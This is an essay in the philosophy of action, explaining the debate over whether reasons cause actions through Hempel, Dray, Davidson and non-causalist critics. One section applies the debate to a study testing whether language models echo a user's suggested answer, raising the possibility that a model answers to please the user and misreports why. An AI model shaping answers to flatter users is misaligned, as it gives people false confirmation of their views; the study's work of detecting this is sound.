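# Whether beliefs and reasons explain behaviour or only describe it, in people and in AI systems

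## What is asked when we ask why someone acted

People explain what others do by citing their beliefs, desires and reasons. For example, someone might say that a woman opened the window because she wanted air and believed that opening it would let air in. Philosophers disagree about what such an explanation does. Some hold that it identifies the causes of her action, others that it explains the action without identifying causes, and still others that it only describes her behaviour in a convenient vocabulary. The dispute belongs to the philosophy of mind and action, and grew out of older arguments about how historians explain the past. It now also covers computer programs that answer questions in ordinary language, because people talk about them in the same terms.

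Someone who asks why the woman at the window opened it could get three different answers. A physiologist could say that signals from her brain travelled down her spinal cord and made her arm muscles contract. Someone else could point out that gas was leaking from the cooker, which was an excellent reason to open the window, although she had not smelt it and it had nothing to do with her getting up. Most people would say that the room was stuffy and she wanted air.

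All of these can be true at once. Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reasons for Action*, 2016). The gas leak is a normative reason, and the stuffiness is a motivating one. One fact can be both. In the encyclopedia's example, a Chancellor, the British finance minister, introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason to introduce it and may also be her reason. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The effect on obesity still favours the tax, but it is not why she acted, even if she knows about it.

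The reason for which someone acted is the one she acted on, which may not be the only reason she had. Suppose the woman also wanted to hear whether her bus was coming, and knew that she would hear it better with the window open. She then had two reasons to open it, but she may have acted on only one of them. A reason explanation explains an action by the agent's own reasons for doing it. The signals in her spinal cord are not reasons of this kind, and neither are some psychological facts. It may be true that she opened the window because she is restless, but her restlessness was not a consideration she acted on.

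Beliefs, desires and intentions each have a content, which usually follows the word "that", as in "she believes that the room is stuffy". Philosophers call these states propositional attitudes. If you ask the woman why she acted, though, she will probably mention the room and not her own mind. Alvarez (2013), in *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*, describes a person who waters her plants at dusk because water evaporates quickly in bright sunshine. Alvarez argues that her reason is that fact about water, not her belief in it. Still, the fact could not have moved her if she had been unaware of it, and if her goal had been to waste as much water as possible, knowing it would not explain why she watered at dusk. This suggests that the explanation has to mention what she believed and wanted, whatever we call her reason. The case for this is strongest when the agent is wrong.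 If the room was airy and the woman had a fever, "because it was stuffy" is false, and the explanation has to be "because she thought it was stuffy". Some philosophers reply that the explanation presupposes her belief and her goal, but that neither of them explains the action.

### Explaining and describing

A doctor who traces a patient's fever to a bacterial infection has explained the fever. Saying that the patient has pyrexia doesn't explain it, because "pyrexia" is just the medical word for fever and gives the doctor no new information. The infection is distinct from the fever. A person can have the infection without the fever, treating it should bring the temperature down, and a doctor who knows about it knows what else to look for.

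Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) wrote in *The Logic of Explanation* that science tries to answer "why?" as well as "what?" and so to go beyond mere description. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel gave an example of a valid argument that doesn't explain its conclusion. The rule of logic that lets us infer "the soap bubbles first expanded" from "the soap bubbles first expanded and then receded" doesn't tell us why they expanded.

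In the window example, "she wanted air" may explain why she opened the window, as an infection explains a fever, or only describe what she did, as "pyrexia" only names the fever. If it explains, her wanting air accounts for her opening the window, perhaps by causing it, perhaps by showing what made it worth doing. If it only describes, "she wanted air" is a description of how she behaved or tends to behave, and any explanation must come from something else.

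Some answers fall between explaining an action and describing it. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle pointed out that we can say a pane broke because it was brittle. Brittleness is not an extra event before the breaking, but we learn more from "brittle" than from "broke", because we learn what to expect the next time a stone is thrown. William Dray, in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957), discusses historians' explanations of this type, such as that Disraeli attacked Peel because he was ambitious, which places the attack within a wider pattern of what Disraeli did and would do. Such explanations can be empty. For example, one historian wrote that centralization is in the blood of Frenchmen, and another complained that this meant only that the French preferred centralized administration because they had the habit of preferring it. The parties to the debate disagree about whether fitting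 an action into a pattern counts as explaining it.

### Hempel's demand for laws

Hempel held that general laws separate an explanation from a description. His soap bubble example comes from the philosopher John Dewey, who noticed while washing dishes that when he stood hot glasses upside down on a plate, bubbles grew out from under the rims, stopped, and then shrank back into the glasses. The glasses had trapped cool air, which expanded as it warmed and pushed the soap film outwards, then contracted as the glass cooled. Written out in full, the explanation is an argument. Some premises state particular facts (the glasses were hot, there was soapy water on the plate), others state laws (how gases expand, how heat passes between bodies), and the conclusion is that the bubbles grew and receded. The laws must be needed to derive the conclusion, because without the gas laws the warming of the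 air is just something that happened before the bubbles grew.

A full explanation could therefore have served as a prediction if someone had put it together in time. Hempel and Oppenheim applied this to human action as well. They treated a motive as one of the conditions that hold before an action, which explains the action only together with laws connecting such motives to such actions. They did not mind that motives cannot be observed directly, since physicists also rely on indirect tests to find out about electric charges. But they worried that people can easily invent a motive once the action is over. They asked for independent evidence of the motive and for suitable laws, and thought that many everyday explanations had neither.

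The laws are hard to find. "People who want air and believe that opening a window will let it in open the window" is false, because they may leave it shut if it is raining, a baby is asleep, or the window belongs to someone else. Discussing a 1946 collapse in cotton prices, Hempel and Oppenheim conceded that nobody could yet state the relevant regularities of behaviour precisely, and that the explanation was therefore incomplete. Hempel called such accounts in history "explanation sketches", which further research would fill in.

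### Understanding people and explaining nature

Many historians and philosophers thought that explaining actions by general laws was the wrong aim. An older view held that we explain natural events from outside, by finding regularities, but understand people by grasping what they were thinking. On this view, explanation and understanding are rival aims, and only understanding suits human beings. R. G. Collingwood, the philosopher of history, held that an action has a "thought-side", and that a historian who has discovered the thought already understands the action, so bringing it under a law would add nothing. The historian Herbert Butterfield wrote of seeing the personalities of the past from the inside, as an actor might feel a part.

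Hempel answered that imagining oneself in another person's place can suggest hypotheses, but explanation does not require it, and even doing it perfectly does not guarantee a correct explanation. A historian who cannot imagine being a paranoid ruler, for example, can still use abnormal psychology to explain some of what the ruler did.

Dray agreed that empathy guarantees nothing but thought that Hempel had missed the point of it. His main example is Louis XIV, who in the summer of 1688 withdrew military pressure from Holland and so left William of Orange free to invade England. The historian G. M. Trevelyan explains this by reconstructing Louis's calculation that, if William landed, England would sink into a long civil war and Louis could meanwhile conquer Europe at leisure. Louis was badly mistaken, but given his beliefs and aims, withdrawing was, in Dray's phrase, "the thing to have done".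 Dray called this kind of account rational explanation and held that it always contains an element of appraisal. The historian need not share Louis's aims or beliefs, and Louis need not have recited the calculation to himself. But the historian must do more than record the reasons an agent gave; he must be able to work through the calculation and see that it is sound on Louis's premises.

Dray admitted that a rational explanation has some generality, since a good reason for Louis would be a good reason for anyone relevantly like him. But he thought this was the generality of a principle of action, which can survive exceptions that would count against a law. If people often sit and suffer in stuffy rooms, that is evidence against the law that people in stuffy rooms open windows. The principle that opening the window is the thing to do in a stuffy room can still hold, and it can still explain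 why the woman who acted on it opened the window. The word "because" doesn't show which kind of generality is meant. Trevelyan remarks that it is no wonder King William, with his weak lungs, lived out of reach of the London smoke when he could. Dray notes that this might mean that anyone in his position would have done so, or that any sensible person would have.

*Dray on Rational Explanation* (1966) puts the two accounts side by side, in a form close to this:

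| | Hempel | Dray |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | A faced circumstances C | A faced circumstances C |
| Agent | A was at the time a rational agent | |
| Link | Rational agents who face C will probably do x | For someone who faces C, the thing to do is x |
| Conclusion | So A did x | So A did x |

(Patten discusses a stricter version in which Hempel's law has no "probably".)

Hempel objected that Dray's linking premise states a norm. Even if x was the sensible thing to do, it does not follow that A did it, since people often fail to do the sensible thing. To explain why A did x, we need a fact about A, roughly that he was disposed to act on the norm. Hempel seems right about the inference, and Dray's book offers little to connect the norm to the action beyond a general presumption that people act for sufficient reason, which contrary evidence can defeat.

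But Hempel's repair is not obviously better. If "rational agent" just means someone who does the thing to do, his law is true by definition and explains little more than calling a fever "pyrexia" does. If it means something we can check separately, the law is an empirical claim with many apparent exceptions. The repair also leaves out what Dray cared about, since a law connecting circumstances with behaviour could hold even where the behaviour made no sense from the agent's point of view.

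The argument over history contributed to a wider consensus in the mid-twentieth century that reasons are not causes. Alvarez names Ryle and Wittgenstein and his followers as the other sources. Donald Davidson overturned that consensus in 1963 by arguing that without causes we cannot tell the reason someone acted on from a reason she merely had. D'Oro (2011), in *Reasons and causes*, attributes the later dominance of Davidson's view largely to a change in what philosophers thought philosophical analysis was for, rather than to his argument.

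Four answers to the original question are still in play:

- Causalism holds that reason explanations are causal explanations, so that the woman's wanting air and her belief about the window brought about her opening it.
- Non-causalism holds that reason explanations do explain, but by showing the point of an action or what spoke for it in the agent's eyes, without citing causes.
- Interpretivism holds that having beliefs and desires consists in being someone whose behaviour makes good sense to an interpreter who attributes them.
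- The fourth view is that attributions of belief and desire only describe what people do and are apt to do, and that the explanation lies elsewhere, for instance in the nervous system.

### A suggested answer

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. It produces whole answers by picking a piece, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Its developers use an automatic procedure to adjust a very large set of internal numbers until the program predicts existing text well and responds usefully to requests. They do not write rules for what it should answer.

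In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) study cases where a user asks a language model a question and suggests an answer. For example, a user might ask for the capital of Australia and add that she thinks it is Canberra. If the model answers "Canberra", did it do so because of her suggestion?

The model's answer can match the user's suggestion whether or not the suggestion influenced it. If the model would have answered "Canberra" anyway, the user has gained some independent support for her opinion, but if it answered "Canberra" only because she had, she has no new evidence. To distinguish these cases, Zhou and colleagues ask the same question four more times without the suggestion. Where the original answer matched the suggestion, they count the suggestion as influential if at most one of the four new answers matches it, and as non-influential if three or four do.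 If two match, they leave the case unscored. They then ask a separate question, whether models report such influence correctly.

The procedure tests for dependence by changing or removing a supposed reason, holding the rest fixed, and checking whether the behaviour changes. It does not show what went on inside the person or model. As Zhou and colleagues say, a suggestion that reinforced an answer the model would have given anyway counts as non-influential. Likewise, if the woman at the window would have got up anyway to listen for her bus, removing the stuffiness would have changed nothing, even though the stuffiness may have been what got her out of her chair.

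Asking the model directly is ambiguous in a way that Hempel warned about. "Why Canberra?" can be a request for grounds for believing that Canberra is the capital, or for an explanation of why the model gave that answer. A reply that mentions the seat of parliament gives good grounds but may have nothing to do with how the model arrived at its answer.

As in the window example, "why?" has different answers here. One is a long account of the numbers passing through the network. Another may be a fact that would justify deferring to the user, such as that she is a geographer, whether or not anything in the model registers it. If the model is the sort of thing that acts for reasons, a third may be the reason for which it answered as it did. Perhaps it took her word as evidence, or was trying to please her. Removing the suggestion can show that the answer depended on it, but that is not enough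 for a reason explanation, because an answer could also depend on a stray comma in the question, which nobody would call the model's reason.

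## Davidson's case that reasons are causes

Donald Davidson held that a reason for which someone acts must both make sense of the action from the agent's point of view and cause it. A stray comma may change a language model's answer, but it is not a reason because it does not make sense of the answer in this way. The woman at the window could want to listen for her bus and not act on that desire, so a desire that makes sense of her action may still not be the reason she acted.

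Davidson argued that reasons are causes in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), now the first chapter of his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Lepore and Ludwig, in *Davidson*, trace the paper to a dissertation he supervised at Stanford. The student, Dan Bennett, had spent a year in England with Elizabeth Anscombe and Stuart Hampshire. Thinking about the dissertation led Davidson to believe that nothing about reason explanations prevents them from being causal. Most of his colleagues disagreed. *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives the example of Gilbert, who kneels because he has decided to propose to Gertrude. Those colleagues would have accepted this explanation but denied that Gilbert's decision caused him to kneel.

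### The primary reason and the light switch

Davidson says that when someone acts for a reason, something about the action appeals to her. We can therefore credit her with a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. He calls the attitude a "pro attitude" and the pair a primary reason. The woman at the window has a pro attitude towards letting air in, and believes that opening the window will do it.

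Pro attitudes include moral principles, tastes, social conventions and passing urges as well as desires. A man's lifelong yen to drink a can of paint also counts, even if he never thinks it is worth doing, including when he gives in.

Davidson defends two theses about primary reasons. The first is that we understand how any reason explains an action if and only if we can see, at least roughly, what the primary reason was. The second is that the primary reason is the action's cause. A philosopher can accept the first thesis and reject the second.

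Many explanations of action mention no belief or desire, and the thesis about understanding has to account for them. Davidson answers that we leave out whatever the listener can fill in. If a gardener says she is pulling weeds because she wants a beautiful lawn, she need not add that she thinks weeding will help. "He left the party out of claustrophobia" explains his leaving because we know that people want to get away from what they fear. Gilbert Ryle had analysed "he boasted from vanity" as saying that the boast was an instance of the man's general tendency to do whatever he thinks will win him admiration. Davidson points out that this analysis already mentions what the man wants and what he thinks will get it, so it relies on a primary reason too.

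Davidson's best-known example shows that a primary reason explains an action only under a description. Davidson comes home, flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler to the fact that he is home. On his view he has done one thing, which we can describe in four ways. His reason for flipping the switch was that he wanted to turn on the light. If a reason explained an action under every description, this would also be his reason for alerting the prowler, which it was not. The belief in the pair therefore has to be about the action under the description being explained. Ferrero explains in *Intention* that the same action is intentional as a flipping of the switch and unintentional as an alerting of the prowler.

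Saying that one action has several descriptions can sound like a trick. Hornsby suggests saying more plainly that there is one action, and that considering its different descriptions just means considering the different things the person did, such as flipping the switch and turning on the light.

In a later essay, Davidson describes a man who boards a plane marked "London" because he wants to fly to London, England. The plane is going to London, Ontario. The man's belief and desire explain why he boarded the plane marked "London", but they explain why he boarded a plane to Ontario only if we add where the plane was going, which he didn't know.

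### From having a reason to acting on it

Nothing in the account so far requires reasons to be causes. A primary reason shows that the action had something in its favour from the agent's point of view, and William Dray thought historians explain actions by showing this. Davidson agrees that every explanation that gives a reason justifies the action in this thin sense. But he objects that a person can have a reason for an action and perform it, yet not perform it for that reason.

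In Capraru's *Why are people often rational?*, Amelie has two reasons to travel to Chicago, to see Carol and to see Steve. She goes in order to see Carol, though she also wants to see Steve and knows that the trip would let her. Either wish, together with the belief that the trip would satisfy it, makes the journey reasonable. If explaining an action only meant showing what made it reasonable, both pairs of wish and belief would explain the trip equally well. But Amelie went in order to see Carol, so we also need to know how that wish differs from her wish to see Steve.

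Davidson answers that the wish to see Carol caused her to go. Suppose a house that burned down had both faulty wiring and a tenant who smoked in bed. Either could have started the fire, so an investigator who says that the wiring caused it is saying more than that the wiring was dangerous. Davidson proposes that "because" in "she went because she wanted to see Carol" refers to this same familiar relation of causation, which can hold between the wiring and the fire without holding between the cigarette and the fire.

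Amelie might still have gone if Carol had been away. Capraru says that, other things being equal, she would have stayed at home, but her wish to see Steve might have been enough to get her there. In such a case, as with the woman who would have got up anyway to listen for her bus, testing whether the action depended on a reason fails to identify the reason the person acted on. Davidson accepts in a later essay that someone may do of his own free will what other causes would have made him do anyway.

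Some of Davidson's opponents thought they could explain the "because" without causes, by placing the action in a pattern. A. I. Melden's example was a driver who raises his arm before a turn. We understand the movement when we learn that it was a signal, because we know the rules of the road and see how the action fits them. Davidson agrees that this kind of redescription explains, but asks what the pattern is. If it is the pattern of an action done for a reason, it includes the relation we are trying to understand. If it is only that a driver who knows the rules approached a turn and raised his arm, he had a reason to signal, but he may have raised his arm to wave to a friend.

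Davidson's argument is an inference to the best explanation. Everyone recognises a difference between a reason someone had and the reason on which she acted, and Davidson argues that causation explains it best. He rests his case on the lack of "a satisfactory alternative", so the argument's strength depends on how weak the alternatives are. Non-causalists have since proposed several, including that the intention with which someone acts determines which reason she acted on.

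### Four objections and his replies

Davidson's opponents thought they could show that reasons cannot be causes. One of their arguments was that beliefs and desires are states, which may last for years, while causes are events. Davidson replies that we often name states as causes, as when we say that a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect. But a defect that had been there for ten years does not explain why the bridge fell on Tuesday, and he accepts that some event must have set off the collapse. With actions, he says, such events are usually easy to find. A desire to hurt someone may arise when she angers you, and the driver raised his arm when he noticed his turn coming up.

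Melden had challenged causalists to name an event common to every case in which a driver signals by raising his arm. Davidson admits that there isn't one, but replies that no single event precedes every bridge collapse either. When a person cannot say why she acted just when she did, he thinks we are like engineers who know about a bridge's defect and are sure that something set off its collapse, but don't know what. That confidence comes from assuming that actions have causes like other events, which his opponents did not grant. His reply also makes "the primary reason is the cause" a kind of shorthand because, as Ferrero notes, the attitudes that make up the reason are standing conditions, and only their onset is an event that can bring the action about.

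The most influential objection was the logical-connection argument. *Functional Explanations* (2014) lays out its two premises. The first, which goes back to David Hume, is that a cause and its effect are only contingently related, so we can never infer one from the other by logic alone. The second is that reasons and actions are conceptually connected, since part of what we mean by saying that someone wants air is that she is apt to do what she thinks will let some in. The conclusion is that reasons do not cause actions. The conceptual connection also seemed to show that Hempel's laws were unnecessary, because if wanting and believing already imply acting, we need no law to infer the action.

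Davidson answers that logical connections hold between descriptions, whereas causation holds between events, however we describe them. Suppose that a storm caused a flood. Then "the cause of the flood caused the flood" is true by logic alone, but the storm still caused the flood. Similarly, calling an injury a burn describes it by its cause, but the injury is still a separate event from the contact with the fire.

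He also doubts that the connection is as tight as the argument needs. Someone can want to turn on the light and not do it. Hunter (2015), in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge*, adds that she could want this even if she had never turned on a light. Her desire is for a kind of event, and any of countless flicks of the switch would satisfy it, so the desire can exist before the particular action it causes.

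Even if wanting did imply acting, explaining an action by a desire would still be informative. "It dissolved because it was water-soluble" is slightly informative, since something that dissolves in water on one occasion might have dissolved for another reason. Explanations that cite desires are more informative, because desires are also evident in feelings and other behaviour, and no single test defines them.

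Raatikainen describes a later version of the logical-connection argument by G. H. von Wright, who assigned causal explanation to the natural sciences and explanation by intentions and goals to the study of human beings. But the original argument draws a conclusion about what causes what from premises about how we describe reasons and actions, so Davidson's distinction between events and their descriptions removes its force.

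Another objection is that people do not know their reasons in the way they know causes. The woman at the window can say why she opened it without observing herself or collecting evidence, whereas we normally learn about causes by observation and induction. Davidson replies partly that she can be wrong about her reason. He imagines someone who poisons Charles, wanting both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and who may be mistaken about which motive made him do it. He adds that we do not always need repeated observations to know a particular cause, because one case can be enough to persuade us. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, objects that this only shows that the two kinds of knowledge are compatible, and does not explain how we could know a cause the way we know our reasons. That criticism seems fair, although Davidson has still answered the original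 objection.

Melden also worried that an agent whose desires cause his movements is a helpless victim of what goes on inside him. Davidson suspects this worry comes from assuming that every cause needs someone who does the causing. If the agent causes his own action, we can ask what caused him to do that, and so on without end. If something else causes it, he seems to be a puppet. But a storm causes a flood without anyone doing anything, and a desire can cause an agent's action without being a second agent inside him.

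### Causes without psychological laws

Davidson took longest to answer the objection about laws. H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré, who wrote about causation in the law, accepted that ordinary causal claims imply generalizations. But they denied that "she did it because he threatened her" implies that she would do the same if he threatened her again. They concluded that motives are not ordinary causes.

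Hempel would have looked for better generalizations that distinguished between kinds of threat and kinds of people. Davidson thought that this would never produce real laws. The consideration that looks like *the* reason afterwards was often one of many at the time, and to predict the action we would need to know how the agent would weigh them all. Davidson agreed with Hempel that reason explanations are causal, and with Hempel's critics that they don't rest on laws about reasons.

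He reconciled these positions by distinguishing two readings of "causes imply laws". It might mean that whenever A causes B, there is a law about the kinds of things we mention in describing A and B, or only that some law covers the two events under some description. The weaker claim is enough for causation. Suppose that a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law about events reported on page 5 of the *Times*, and Davidson thinks it only slightly less silly to look for one about hurricanes and catastrophes. A law that predicted the damage precisely would be stated in the terms of physics. We can also be certain that a rock broke a window without knowing any law about which blows break which windows.

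In "Mental Events" (1970) he built this into a general theory of mind. He started from three principles that seem to conflict:

- Some mental events cause physical events, and physical events cause mental ones.
- Where one event causes another, a strict law covers them.
- No strict laws allow us to predict or explain mental events.

If noticing the stuffy air caused the woman's arm to move, then by the principle about causes and laws, the noticing and the movement fall under a strict law. That law must describe the noticing in physical terms, because there are no strict laws in mental terms. An event with a physical description is a physical event, so her noticing the stuffiness was a physical event, presumably in her brain. The three principles are consistent because causation relates events however we describe them, while laws cover events only as described in a particular vocabulary.

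Davidson called the result anomalous monism. It is monism because every mental event that causes or results from a physical one is itself physical, and anomalous because no strict law covers such events as mental. He located it among four possible views:

| | Mental events are physical events | Mental events are not physical events |
|---|---|---|
| Strict laws connect the mental and the physical | Nomological monism, which includes standard materialism | Nomological dualism, for instance the view that mental events are by-products of the brain |
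| No strict laws connect them | Anomalous monism, Davidson's view | Anomalous dualism, which he ascribes to the followers of Descartes |

Davidson's claim is about particular events, so two people who both notice that a room is stuffy need not have the same kind of brain event. But the mental depends on the physical, in the sense that two events cannot be alike in every physical respect and differ in some mental respect.

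Davidson denies strict laws because, he argues, we cannot attribute beliefs and desires one at a time. Suppose we define believing that there is life on Mars as being apt to say "yes" when asked whether there is. We would have to add that the person understands English, means to answer, and has taken the sounds as a question, and each addition brings in another mental condition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* discusses his example of the truism that someone who wants an acorn omelette will generally eat one if she has the chance and no other desire overrides this one. The truism resembles a rough law, but we cannot establish in advance whether its conditions hold, whereas we can for a body falling in a vacuum. We work out what she wants by fitting it to her other attitudes, and part of our evidence is whether she eats the omelette. We must also attribute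 attitudes that make her reasonably rational, a requirement with no counterpart in physics.

Davidson accepts part of the logical-connection argument. He agrees that we do not check desires and actions separately, the way we check rocks and windows. He takes this as a reason to deny that laws connect desires to actions, but not to deny that desires cause actions.

Davidson thinks generalizations about what people want and do are still useful as evidence that some exact law applies in a given case. He calls a rough generalization homonomic if it can be made exact by adding conditions in the same vocabulary, and heteronomic if it can be made exact only in a different vocabulary. Homonomic generalizations are mostly found in physics, while "people who want air open windows" is heteronomic.

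The theory depends heavily on the principle that causes fall under strict laws. A philosopher who thinks one event can cause another without a strict law can accept the 1963 argument but reject the monism. Those who accept both must ask whether the woman's desire for air causes anything *as a desire* if the laws involved concern only its physical features.

### The climber and the right way

Even in 1963 Davidson did not claim that a matching belief and desire need only cause what someone does for her to be acting for a reason. Ten years later, in "Freedom to Act", he gave an example that shows why. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This belief and desire so unnerve him that his hand slackens and the man falls. The belief and desire would have made sense of letting go, and they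 caused it, but he did not let go for that reason, or even intentionally.

Brewer says that the reason-giving relation is causally irrelevant in the same case. The climber's thoughts frightened him, and any equally frightening thought might have made his hand slip, whether or not it gave him a reason to let go. Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains. They agree that the belief and desire must cause the action "in the right way", but it is difficult to say what that way is.

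Some deviant causal chains go wrong outside the agent's body. In an example of Bennett's, a man tries to shoot someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The philosopher David Armstrong proposed that, for an act to be intentional, events must at least roughly follow the course the agent had in mind. The gunman expected the bullet to hit his victim, but the pigs killed him instead, so on this view the killing was not intentional. Davidson was not sure that the proposal works even in this case. It does not help with the climber, because the chain there goes wrong between his thoughts and the movement of his hand. Once the rope went slack, his partner fell exactly as he had pictured.

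Davidson argues that adding a step does not solve the problem. On this proposal, the belief and desire must first cause the climber to want to loosen his hold, and this want must then cause him to loosen it. But the want might also unnerve him, so we would still have to ask how it caused the movement.

Speaks describes a more ambitious answer that he finds in Kieran Setiya's work. It distinguishes basic actions, such as moving a hand, from what we do by means of them, such as turning on a light. An agent's attitudes cause a basic action in the right way if they keep guiding the movement while it happens. They cause the other actions in the right way if they do so according to a plan. This seems to fit the climber's case, because if his grip had loosened too slowly, his desire to be rid of the weight would not have made him open his hand further. But the answer still has to explain what counts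 as guidance. The reflexes that keep a passenger upright on a swaying bus also correct her movements as they happen, though she does not make those corrections for a reason.

Another response to the climber case is that the climber doesn't know what he is doing. Hunter argues that Davidson agreed with Anscombe that someone who acts intentionally is aware of what she is doing, and that the climber has no such awareness of letting go. The requirement has to be loose, because Davidson holds that a man who presses hard as he writes, trying to make ten carbon copies, makes them intentionally if he succeeds, even though he doesn't know that he is succeeding. He only has to know what he is doing under some description, such as that he is writing. Hunter wonders why Davidson did not use this requirement against the climber case, and suggests that he may not have seen how it would help to say which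 reasons explain an action. Amelie, for instance, is fully aware that she is travelling to Chicago, but we can't tell from this whether she is going to see Carol or Steve.

Speaks also considers a more modest response, modelled on theories of perception. Roughly, you see a tree when it causes your experience in the right way, and philosophers can leave it to scientists to discover how light and the eye produce this experience. Similarly, neuroscientists might discover how beliefs and desires normally produce movements.

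Davidson was less hopeful because of his view of laws. He argued that a complete account of the right way for reasons to cause an action would state exactly when people act intentionally, and so would amount to a law. A law stated in mental terms would need a clause like "and no other desire overrides this one", but usually the only sign that a desire overrides the others is that the person acts on it. Even with that clause, a person might have the desire and the belief and fail to put them together. A law stated in physical terms would have to connect the physical with the mental, and he had argued that no strict law does. So he gave up the search, and wrote that the unavoidable mention of causality here is "a cloak for ignorance". Ferrero thinks Davidson did not see this as a threat to his view, because on that view deviance is a matter of psychology and rationality, which causal laws do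 not cover.

This is still a problem for Davidson. He had complained that his opponents could not explain the "because" in "she did it because she wanted to", and his own explanation now relies on an unexplained "in the right way". Speaks asks whether this leaves him any better off than they are. He is somewhat better off, because the climber example shows only that causation is not sufficient for acting on a reason. It may still be necessary, in which case the wish to see Steve was not Amelie's reason if it had no effect on what she did. But his account no longer fully explains what makes the wish to see Carol her reason for going.

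### Three claims about reasons and causes

"Reasons are causes" can mean several things, and Capraru distinguishes three claims that Davidson defended together. Arguments for one may not support the others. Basic causalism holds that the reasons for which we act cause our actions. Essential causalism holds that causation is what makes something the reason for which a person acted. Conceptual causalism holds that causation is part of our concept of acting for a reason, so that explaining an action by its reasons is a kind of causal explanation.

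Basic causalism could be true while essential causalism is false. Perhaps Amelie's wish to see Carol causes her trip, but the intention with which she goes makes that wish her reason for going. Davidson's challenge bears most directly on essential causalism, because the challenge is to say what distinguishes one reason from another.

Capraru thinks that non-causalists have answered that challenge, and offers a separate argument for basic causalism. People often do what they have reason to do, and we can predict their actions from their reasons. We should expect this if reasons cause actions, but otherwise it looks like a staggering coincidence. He means the argument to shift the burden of proof to non-causalists and does not claim to refute them. The correlation could also arise because something in the brain produces both the desire and the movement, so the argument works only if we can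 rule that out.

Even basic causalism must be stated carefully, because philosophers disagree about whether reasons are mental states, as Davidson holds, or facts outside the mind, as Alvarez holds. Glock sees this as the real conflict between Davidson and his critics. If Amelie's reason for going to Chicago is the fact that Carol is there, a causalist can still say that Amelie's awareness of that fact, together with her wish to see Carol, caused her to go.

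The claim about explanation is the easiest to separate from the others, with the help of Davidson's own distinctions. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jack wakes Jill by stomping around the room. His walking caused her to wake, because the walking and the stomping were the same event. But "because he was walking" may not explain why she woke, while "because he was stomping" may. So whether a cause explains its effect can depend on how the cause is described.

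According to *Three grades of normative involvement* (2005), Mark Risjord gives norms a full role in explaining actions. He argues that reasons are causes but that reason explanations are not causal explanations. On this view, the woman's wanting air caused her to open the window, but citing it as her reason shows why opening the window was appropriate given what she wanted and believed, and a causal relation cannot show that. Dray could accept much of this. Davidson would reply that a reason explanation both gives the cause of the action and justifies it, and that justifying the action is what sets it apart from other causal explanations. In his favour, "she opened it because she wanted air" seems false if her wanting air had no effect on her. Risjord's side can answer that an explanation may require a causal connection without explaining by means of it, just as a letter explaining a disagreement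 must be delivered before anyone can learn from it, although the delivery is not part of the explanation.

Other critics question the example behind the challenge. Davidson assumes that a person can have two reasons for an action and act on only one of them. We do say such things, and Amelie may sincerely report that she went to see Carol and that Steve had nothing to do with it. But she is reporting how she reasoned, and her report may not be a reliable guide to what moved her. Davidson allowed that someone with two motives for poisoning Charles could be wrong about which one moved them. If Amelie's word is our only evidence, both wishes may always contribute something.

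But we often have more than her word. If Steve has lived in Chicago for years without a visit from Amelie, and she books her ticket the day Carol moves there, the wish to see Carol plainly made a difference that the wish to see Steve had not. The challenge doesn't require showing that the wish to see Steve contributed nothing, which is harder, since it might have made the fare seem a little more worth paying. If the wish to see Carol mattered more, something has to account for that difference too, even though both wishes make equally good sense of the trip.

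## The case that reasons explain without being causes

Non-causalists think that giving a reason for an action explains it by saying what the agent was trying to do, without naming a cause. Kietzmann (2022) reports that most philosophers think the causalists won the debate that Davidson reopened in 1963. But Davidson argued from the lack of a satisfactory alternative to causalism, and non-causalists have since developed several alternatives.

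### A push into the river

In one of his lectures, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined walking along a river with a student, James Taylor, who suddenly stretches out his arm and pushes him into the water. Taylor might have been pointing at something, or he might have subconsciously hated Wittgenstein. *Davidsonian Causalism and Wittgensteinian Anti-Causalism* (Queloz, 2018) uses the case to show how much can be explained without citing causes.

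Wittgenstein thought that we would accept the pointing explanation if Taylor had never shown any unfriendly feelings, if a church steeple was in his field of vision, and if he was a truthful person who said he had been pointing. Other facts would support the hatred explanation. Suppose it often happened that people who were obviously pointing at something knocked a companion into the water, and that the companion resembled the pointer's father. We would then start to take an unconscious motive seriously. Queloz collects the kinds of evidence that Wittgenstein thought relevant:

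- the agent's words and behaviour at the moment of acting
- her words and behaviour before and afterwards, especially any answer she gave when someone asked for her reasons
- which reasons had weighed with her in similar situations
- what is in or out of character for her
- what she would have said and done if someone had asked for her reasons
- her abilities, such as whether she speaks a certain language

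We can use this evidence without examining Taylor's brain or knowing a law of psychology, and it shows us what he did. If he was pointing out a steeple to a friend, what happened was an accident, but if he acted on hatred, he attacked someone. Even denying a reason can show what a person is doing. Someone who says "I'm leaving the room, but not because you tell me to" makes clear that she isn't obeying.

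Davidson agreed that giving a reason redescribes the action, but he thought the new description worked by mentioning a cause, as calling an injury a "burn" does. Wittgenstein's followers think the new description works by mentioning the action's setting. A woman who makes a mark on paper may be writing her name, and by doing so may be signing a letter, a cheque or a will. Which of these she is doing depends on customs and institutions. In a society without banks nobody could sign a cheque, whatever went on in their brain, and nobody could intend to play chess if the game did not exist. A complete account of what moved her hand would therefore leave out what she was doing, unless it also described the relevant customs and institutions.

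### Weight in deliberation and fit with a pattern

Davidson challenged his opponents to say, without appealing to causes, what separates the reason someone acted on from other reasons she had. Queloz distinguishes two answers, using labels from Glock. Deliberationism holds that the reason she acted on is the one that weighed most in her deliberation. Patternalism holds that it is the one that makes best sense of the whole pattern of what she says and does.

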